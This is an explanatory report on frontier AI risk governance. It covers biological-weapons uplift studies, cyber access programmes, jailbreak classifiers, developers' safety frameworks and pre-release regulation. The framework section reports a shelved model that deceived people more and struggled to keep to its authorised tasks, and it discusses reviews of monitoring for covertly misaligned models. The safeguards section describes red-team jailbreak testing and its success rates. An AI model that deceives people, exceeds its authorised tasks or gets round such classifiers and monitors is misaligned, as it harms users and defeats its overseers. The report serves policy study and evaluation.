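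Critics of Anthropic's programme say that the company exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI recounts that some pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. AISI's results partly support them. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview, but only half as often as the version that partners received later. Restricting access to one model gives defenders little lead if a rival's model is about as capable and easier to obtain, though the size of that lead depends on how well the rival's safeguards work.

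Even if the danger is real, deciding which partners get early access is a problem. A large software company can immediately assign a team to use it, but a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used program may never hear of the offer. Admitting more people protects more software but also creates more accounts that criminals could steal or resellers could rent out. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made this choice themselves, although most of the people a poor choice would harm are neither their partners nor their customers.

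## Testing for biological weapons uplift

A model's ability to help make biological weapons is harder to test than its hacking ability, which can be tested by having it break into a simulated network on its own. Nobody can ethically make a real biological weapon as a test, and a person would have to do most of the laboratory work. Testers therefore measure how much the model helps people (the uplift), using harmless tasks that resemble parts of the dangerous ones.

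### The people and the work

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets one threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, and a higher one for models that substantially help a state weapons programme with its own experts. Few states have such programmes, but many people have science degrees, so a model that crossed the lower threshold could greatly increase the number of people able to do serious harm. Most uplift studies concern people with that much training or less.

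An attacker has to plan, obtain materials, produce the weapon and release it, and can fail at any stage. Specialists told Anthropic that the work is slow, depends on skill and often goes wrong. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) therefore assumes that a beginner would need to ask a model dozens of questions over weeks or months.

People who doubt the danger often point to tacit knowledge, the know-how gained through practice that can't easily be written down. Even if a model describes a delicate procedure perfectly, the reader may still do it badly. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a post from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, that the need for tacit knowledge protects the public less than it seems to. A beginner can learn basic techniques in days with a supervisor, or in weeks alone, while learning to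 diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They think the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, and they note that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. But most of those graduates had teachers, equipment and several years, so the figure is weak evidence about someone working alone and in secret.

### Why the comparison group decides the result

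The uplift that a study finds depends on what the comparison group may use. Suppose that 30% of novices complete a task with a new model:

| What the comparison group uses | Its success rate | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The internet without AI | 10% | 20 percentage points |
| A model from two years ago | 18% | 12 percentage points |
| The best rival model on sale | 28% | 2 percentage points |

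All three figures are correct. The first measures the total AI has added, and the last measures what this release alone adds. Anthropic's safeguards report uses a fixed baseline, the tools attackers had in 2023, and OpenAI similarly used those of 2021. A fixed baseline gets harder to recreate each year. To keep a comparison group away from AI, researchers now have to block AI summaries in ordinary search engines as well as chatbots.

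### Attack plans and written questions

The first large studies asked people to write plans. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, had 36 people plan an imaginary biological attack, some with a model and some with only the internet. It found no significant difference in the quality of their plans. The participants used public models that sometimes refused to help, so the study partly measured refusals. OpenAI avoided this problem in its 2024 study by giving participants a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. It tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

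These studies provide little evidence about later models. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work. The experts answered questions from their own specialities. Until then, developers could argue that a model was safe because experts still beat it on such tests (METR, 2026). Once models began to outscore experts, the tests could no longer rule out danger, but they didn't show how much a model would help a novice.

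Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Novices with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. This comparison favors the novices somewhat, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI. The sample was also small. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice problems, and 47 people who could program did the rest.

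The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices were sometimes rejecting good answers or asking poor questions.

Models also help trained people. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote protocols for a catastrophic scenario. Those with a model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but the judges considered none of the plans fully workable. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute likewise found that models had improved at biology questions but still struggled to complete a whole genetic engineering design task, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

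### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about practical work. Between June and August 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. It randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the misuse classifiers switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Both groups worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus.

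Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, and specialists and professional forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

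Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and in the easiest core task they succeeded about six days sooner. After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

### How both results can be true

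Zhang's novices and Active Site's used models of the same generation, so progress in AI does not explain why the gain was fourfold on computer-based tasks but small in the lab. A lack of lab skill does not fully explain it either. If success required both a correct plan and the skill to carry it out, a model that made a correct plan four times as likely would also make success four times as likely, even if few people had the skill. Active Site's estimate makes a fourfold gain in the lab unlikely, so its novices probably did not get the full benefit of the models' ability on paper.

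Hong and colleagues suggest that this happened because specialists write the test questions. A novice may not know what to ask, or notice that an answer is wrong. The internet was also a strong alternative for routine work, where a demonstration can be more useful than text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The models' advice was also worse than the test scores implied. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task that began with choosing components and a method, which required no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as choosing the right components, but many of them had also asked for wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 people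 who got as far as choosing had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, it suggests that bad advice caused many of the failures that people had attributed to inexperience.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A new trial could therefore find much more uplift, so the 2025 result is not good evidence that December 2026 models are safe.

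Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Laboratory trials with trained people would test this, but teams of experts are harder to recruit, and researchers would have to handle the results more carefully.

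Even a large uplift would not raise the risk of an attack proportionally, because most people who could make a weapon don't want to, and those who want to still face other obstacles. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a fivefold uplift in a future trial to be accompanied by a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This forecast is an opinion, but it gives policymakers a rough idea of what a trial result might mean.

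### Acting because nobody could rule it out

Anthropic had to decide how to protect Claude Opus 4 before any of the laboratory results existed. Its policy required it to treat a new model as having crossed the weapons threshold unless it could show that the model was clearly below it. Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025. The model was clearly better than its predecessor at tasks related to weapons, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried before. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model needed the stricter protections, known as ASL-3, but would apply them "as a precautionary measure". It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, without them.

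OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025. It treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

This rule shifts the burden of proof, as the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle does, but the developer can meet the burden by adding safeguards instead of withholding the model. The measure was also provisional, since Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

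Active Site's trial, which included Claude Opus 4, does not show that Anthropic was too cautious, because it could not rule out a doubling of success and its results appeared nine months after the model's release. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between, with safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are needed. This works only if the developer can still restrict the model after release, so it does not work for models with published weights.

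### What the safeguards are and how well they tested

Anthropic's main protection is a pair of classifiers, one for users' requests and one for the model's answers. At first they covered only biological weapons. To train them, the company wrote a list of forbidden, borderline and harmless uses and had a model generate examples of each. Slower and more accurate programs check conversations afterwards for anything the classifiers missed. Anthropic also pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a jailbreak and watches for jailbreaks on sale. It exempts some organisations from the classifiers after checking them. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a file as large as the weights would take a long time to steal.

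The safeguards mainly target universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject. Anthropic assumes that an attacker needs long and repeated help, so it does not try to stop people from extracting single, widely available facts. It admits that it is less sure of its protection if a short conversation is enough.

The largest test used earlier classifiers designed to block questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past them on the first of eight questions, only four got past them on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. The biological weapons classifiers that Anthropic released were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat. In automated tests, they stopped 99.7% of about 10,000 attempts based on 25 harmful questions and known jailbreak techniques. A determined attacker would also try new techniques, and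 before the release testers found a few jailbreaks that might have been effective.

Anthropic expected that an effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. At that limit, attackers could use a public jailbreak to get past the filter on 36 to 73 days a year. This matters much more if an attacker can save up questions and ask them all on one of those days than if they need steady help for months.

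Developers can quickly repair a classifier after attacks get past it. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a new classifier on variations of earlier attacks, which reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier also blocked 21.5% of the harmless questions in one set of advanced biology problems, up from 17.9%. Few customers ask such questions, but most who do are scientists.

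A newer version appears to be harder to jailbreak and to refuse fewer ordinary requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The researchers all work for Anthropic, so an independent test would be more convincing.

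Good filters at one company do not protect the public from other companies' models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, so the figure mostly reflects other and older models, but an attacker can use those too.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company blocked them although no law required it to. If the people a developer catches are scientists, trials with novices may miss the users who matter most.

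### Protein design and biological design tools

In November 2026 OpenAI showed that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, a job that usually needs specialised biological software. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, and about 11% of the designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body, so a model that designs such molecules could speed up the search for treatments. Similar skills could in principle also help someone design a toxin.

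The result doesn't show that GPT-6 has crossed a weapons threshold. Someone still has to make and test each design, most designs fail, and a protein that attaches to a target is usually not a weapon. The result is also more relevant to trained teams than to the novices in most uplift studies. Blocking all protein design would therefore greatly hinder medicine for an uncertain gain in safety. It seems better to test for the specific harmful uses and give vetted researchers fuller access. But vetting, like early access for cyberdefenders, favours large institutions.

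Developers of specialised biological design tools rarely have this choice, because users can download many of these tools. Researchers have counted more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools released since 2019. Most need an expert to run them, which has limited misuse. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose models could remove the need for an expert. Many of the seven models scored about 80% when asked which tool suited a given function, though all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The models could also operate two of the tools, but most did so unreliably. Giving the models more biological information did not consistently help.

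The leading closed models often refused these tasks, especially those involving viral proteins. These refusals hinder vaccine researchers, who work with viral proteins every day, and an attacker could avoid the refusals by using an open-weight model to run a downloaded tool.

Ordinary compute thresholds miss most biological tools because these tools are much smaller than general-purpose models. President Biden's order, since revoked, had a separate threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of DNA published in 2025, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. This makes the published model harder to misuse, but someone with the skill and the data could train it further on those genomes.

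### Defences outside the model

DNA synthesis screening works whichever model an attacker uses. Laboratories commonly order custom DNA from companies, and companies that screen compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. A plan from a chatbot is much less useful if nobody will supply the materials. But the protection is incomplete because screening in the United States is largely voluntary, and Gounder counts the gaps in screening and in federal rules among the main weaknesses.

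Protein design also makes screening harder, because a new design may not resemble anything on the screening list. In 2025, Microsoft researchers found that screening software missed many AI-altered versions of known toxins. They worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing, and the updated software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

An invented example shows when improving screening helps more than improving a model's filter. Suppose that half of attackers use a hosted model whose filter stops 90% of them, and half use an equally capable open-weight model with no filter. Screening stops 80% of the attackers who reach it. If the two defences work independently, 11% of attackers get past both. Improving the filter to 99% reduces this only to 10.1%, because the filter doesn't affect attackers who use the open-weight model. Improving screening to 90% reduces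 it to 5.5%. If nobody had a capable open-weight model and every attacker used the hosted one, 2% would get past both defences. The better filter would then reduce this to 0.2%, and the better screening would reduce it to 1%.

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a government with a weapons programme can usually obtain both, so other countries mostly have to deter it.

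## Developers' safety frameworks: what they promise and what has been kept

Anthropic put biological weapons filters on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because its own published policy, rather than any law, required them. A policy like this, which links levels of dangerous ability to safeguards and decisions, is called a safety framework. Its core is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability threshold, the developer will have stated safeguards in place before going further. For example, a company might promise that if a model can give a science graduate significant help with a biological weapon, it will not release the model until its filters withstand jailbreaks.

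Sceptics and people worried about the danger can both accept such a promise, because sceptics expect models to stay below the threshold and so don't expect the promise to constrain developers. The difficult case is a model that reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, because the commitment, taken literally, then obliges the developer to stop.

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later in May, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to publish frameworks by February 2025, to name the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI),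 Williams and Freund count eleven companies besides Anthropic that have adopted frameworks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since based rules on these frameworks.

### Three frameworks compared

The table compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The OpenAI column follows the April 2025 text, which the company was reportedly rewriting in August 2026.

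| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned models in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned models |
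| Trigger | A described ability, such as significant help to people with basic technical training | A "High" or "Critical" rating | A "critical capability level" in one of these areas |
| Required safeguard | For weapons, at least the filters and security of 2025; for automated research, security projects, logging, alignment tests and public reports | At High, enough protection before release; at Critical, also during development | Security suited to the level, and an approved argument for safety before general release |
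| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and a trust in some cases | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal safety and compliance councils |
| Is a halt promised? | Only in two situations that depend on competitors | Yes, at Critical, until the company has specified adequate safeguards | No firm promise, though release waits for approval |

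Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattacks, although its Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one of the British government's simulated network attacks. The company's older policy had only listed cyber operations as a subject under assessment, and version 3 dropped even that, along with radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new text, and suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect these risks to reach catastrophic scale. Anthropic still restricted Mythos, so the omission does not mean that it ignores hacking, but outsiders have no written cyber threshold to hold it to.

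At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold are employees or board members of the company that wants to sell it.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Supporters read this as a promise to stop if necessary. The essay *RSPs are pauses done right* describes a scenario in which a developer could not build larger models until it understood its existing ones well enough to show that they were safe.

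Anthropic's promise to keep its restrictions was always conditional. Under the first version of its framework, it could loosen them in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers never took it into account.

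Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 of its policy on 24 February. The policy no longer implies that the company will pause if it cannot keep risk acceptable. It also changes RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop governments from stealing a model's weights, from a company obligation to a recommendation for the whole industry. That standard is stricter than the one Anthropic already meets, and the company kept all its existing protections. Anthropic previously started from strong future safeguards that it could lower if competitors did without them, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

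Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, is not a neutral judge of it. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, now works for Anthropic and is married to its president. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) he gives reasons that others can examine. One is feasibility. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, when the old policy was generally understood to require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting models so tightly that it amounted to a pause.

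He also thinks that pausing alone would achieve little, because some companies not far behind would treat it as an opportunity, and that a pause would not necessarily alarm governments. He uses the term "grey zone" for the period when a developer can no longer show that a model is safe but nobody can yet show that it is dangerous. This zone may be very wide. Anthropic entered it in May 2025 over biological weapons. Nine months later, after an expensive laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

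Karnofsky's most persuasive reason is that the old policy made it harder to assess models honestly. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have forced a costly slowdown with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. His account is valuable because it comes from inside a developer, but it supports more than one remedy. Anthropic removed the required slowdown. A government could instead keep it and have someone other than the developer judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Karnofsky agrees that society can't leave the matter to the companies.

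He does not consider the old policy a failure. He credits it with getting many departments to cooperate on resistance to jailbreaks, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. He is less sure that it helped security, since focusing on preventing theft of the weights may have taken effort away from duller, broader improvements. He concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and that unachievable ones distort priorities.

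Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report admitting high risk will not get the same reaction while the company carries on. They also feared that other developers would copy the weaker promises without the new reporting, and thought that a company blaming a collective problem should push harder for regulation. They later viewed the change more favourably, mainly because Anthropic had added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which they thought helped to make up for the lost promise. They also preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep, and had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still wanted more unconditional commitments, such as minimum spending on safety or board approval for the most capable models.

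Zvi Mowshowitz is less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi). He treats the revision as a matter of trust and says the abandoned commitments include one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. His complaint holds even if Karnofsky is right about the merits, because a company that withdraws one promise, even for good reasons, makes its next promise less reliable.

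### What Anthropic promises now

In place of the pause, Anthropic promises to publish Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Risk Reports are due every three to six months and cover all public models, as well as internal models that add significantly to the risk. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Unlike a safety case, which is meant to show that a model meets a standard, a Risk Report is supposed to give the level of risk, whatever it is. The Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic calls public but not binding.

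One goal Anthropic set itself was to find jailbreaks of its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic judged that it had achieved this with an automated system on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

Anthropic has amended version 3 of its safety framework four times. In April it made explicit that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon. Version 3.4, from July, requires the company to disclose when it has redacted a public Risk Report, but guarantees access to the full text only to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary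 clearance. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December.

The most important amendments concern the threshold for automated research, the point at which AI might speed up its own development. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it sees or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. Because improvements multiply, doubling the rate means squaring the annual gain. For example, if computing power and algorithms each used to improve threefold a year, the combined gain was ninefold, and doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain in a year.

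In July, Anthropic added that AI's contribution does not meet the threshold if overall progress stays level. For example, if research would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI restores the old pace, then AI has doubled the rate of progress but the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a level trend might well stay level. This is sensible for predicting an explosion of progress, but less helpful to someone worried that a company already depends on its models for half its research and may no longer understand everything the models do.

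Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold and clearly no competitor soon will. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only while its lead lasts. The second is when all competitors with such models can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Probably neither situation will arise, because the leading American companies are too close together for a clear lead to be likely, and the second promise doesn't apply if even one competitor with such a model can't make the argument.

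### Marginal risk

These promises depend on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists, including other developers' models. Anthropic may justify continuing on this basis even if the industry's total risk is high. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind has written that whether it adopts some protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

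Total risk can rise under such a rule without any developer breaking it. Suppose again that there are 20 attempts a year at a biological attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success. Every developer promises not to release a model that raises this chance by more than a tenth over the best model already on sale. They take turns releasing models, and each raises the chance by the full tenth. The chance is 0.26% after ten releases and 0.67% after twenty. The expected number of successful attacks has then risen from one every 50 years to one about every seven. A government that would accept an increase of 0.01 successful attacks a year should have objected at the fifth release, even though that release complied with the rule.

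A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, would prevent this, but not the problem that arises when two companies sell equally capable models. In the earlier example, if both companies' filters deny help to the same nine in ten attackers, the two models together add 0.008 attacks a year. If one company drops its filter, every attacker can use its model, and the two models add 0.08. The other company's filter then no longer keeps anyone from getting help, so removing it adds no attacks. Once both filters are gone, each company can truthfully say that restoring its own filter alone would make no difference, even though the two models now add ten times as many attacks as they did with both filters.

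Marginal reasoning is still correct in some cases. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model, a strict filter on a hosted one inconveniences scientists and protects hardly anyone. Anthropic limits the argument to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", which describes a model with published weights much better than a rival's hosted model, since the rival can still add a filter. A leading company's example also affects what others do. If eleven companies have frameworks similar to Anthropic's and some relax theirs when Anthropic does, Anthropic adds more risk than a comparison of models would suggest.

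Version 3 allows Anthropic to rely on marginal-risk arguments, but it must then report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If such an argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also acknowledge significant absolute risk, even where its own share is small. Readers could therefore see total risk rise from one report to the next, but the policy does not require anyone to stop at a particular level.

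### How the promises have held

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have reached only 52%. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks. The grades cover only written policies, so a company with a poor document may still behave carefully. They also predate version 3, which would probably lose marks for dropping the pause and gain some for its reports.

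It is harder to judge whether companies have kept their promises, because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In a review of the first year under its framework, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, left out some basic elicitation methods, and failed to establish the safety margin it had promised in one area. It judged that none of these lapses had mattered much. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

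A more serious concern is that Anthropic has tended to change its requirements shortly before they would have become demanding. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter protections for Opus 4, it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal the weights and that jailbreaks were the likelier route to biological misuse. On 10 February 2026, it said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have obliged it to publish a case explaining how it had reduced the risk of misaligned models. Two weeks later, Version 3 removed the threshold and the obligation that came with it. The public lost less information than the timing suggests, because Anthropic had already begun publishing similar reports voluntarily.

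OpenAI provided the clearest example of a company accepting a commercial cost. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had found that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

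The decision shows that a developer can act on a bad test result even when the product is almost ready, but it is weaker evidence that frameworks work. Deception is not among the three risks that OpenAI tracks in the April 2025 text (weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement), so an outsider can't tell whether a published commitment required the company to hold back a deceptive model or whether it thought the model too poor to sell. The product line was also delayed by only about a month.

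An outside review of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is more informative than the company's own account. On misaligned models, Anthropic argues in the report that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases. If one of these claims is wrong, the others should still hold.

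In October, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

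The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing, which makes the criticism more credible. The version 3 rules for a full external review are stricter. Reviewers may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no relatives, partners or housemates there. The rules do not exclude reviewers with close friends at the company, though the blogger Gyges considered such friendships METR's main weakness.

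An argument that rests on limited capability weakens with each new model. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November, three weeks after the review, Anthropic disclosed in a share filing that it had met its automated research threshold. Anthropic based this determination on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not publish them, so the public cannot check the determination.

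A precautionary policy should allow developers to act on a forecast, since evidence of faster progress arrives only after the research is done. The consequences of such a finding are much milder than they would have been a year earlier. Under the old policy, as Karnofsky describes it, a finding like this would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown if security was not ready. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, test its models' alignment more systematically and report on the results. The rule requiring a full external review of a heavily redacted Risk Report applies only once Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold, and it has not yet concluded that.

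Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and Amodei postponed the next large training run. The company did this although version 3.4 of its safety framework would have required a delay only if it had a clear lead or if all its competitors with comparable models had strong safeguards.

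## Government review and legal duties before release

Anthropic paused its releases in November 2026 without a government order. Governments do have rules that apply to frontier models before release, in four legal forms: disclosure, a duty to assess and mitigate, notice, and a licence.

Under a disclosure rule, a developer must publish certain information about a model, such as its test results, but may release the model whatever the results are. Under a duty to assess and mitigate, the developer must also reduce the risks to an acceptable level. It judges for itself whether it has done so, but a regulator can punish it later if it judged badly. A notice rule requires the developer to tell the government about a model before release, and perhaps to let officials test it, but the developer doesn't need their approval. Under a licensing rule, releasing the model is illegal until an authority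 approves it.

The choice of legal rule matters most when the regulator is slow. Suppose a developer's tests of whether a model can help with dangerous viruses give an ambiguous result, and the regulator has nobody free to examine it for three months. A disclosure or notice rule would let the model go on sale on schedule. A duty to mitigate would too, if the developer believes its safeguards are good enough. In both cases, if the model is dangerous, people could be harmed before the regulator examines the result. A licensing rule would delay the release by three months, which would hurt the developer and its customers even if the model is harmless.

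### Europe, California, New York and China

| Regime | Main legal form | Who is covered | What is due before release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duty to assess and mitigate, with notice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
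| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a transparency report and, for large developers, a safety framework | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Disclosure | Large developers, defined much as in California | Much the same as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
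| China's generative AI measures | Licence, in effect | Services open to the Chinese public that could influence public opinion | Pass a security assessment and register | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Notice, voluntary | Developers that choose to take part | Offer the government up to 30 days' access | None |

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the AI Act's compute threshold, which may be before training ends. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines. It can now also demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. In November 2025, the Commission proposed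 postponing the parts of the Act that cover high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, but it left these duties in place.

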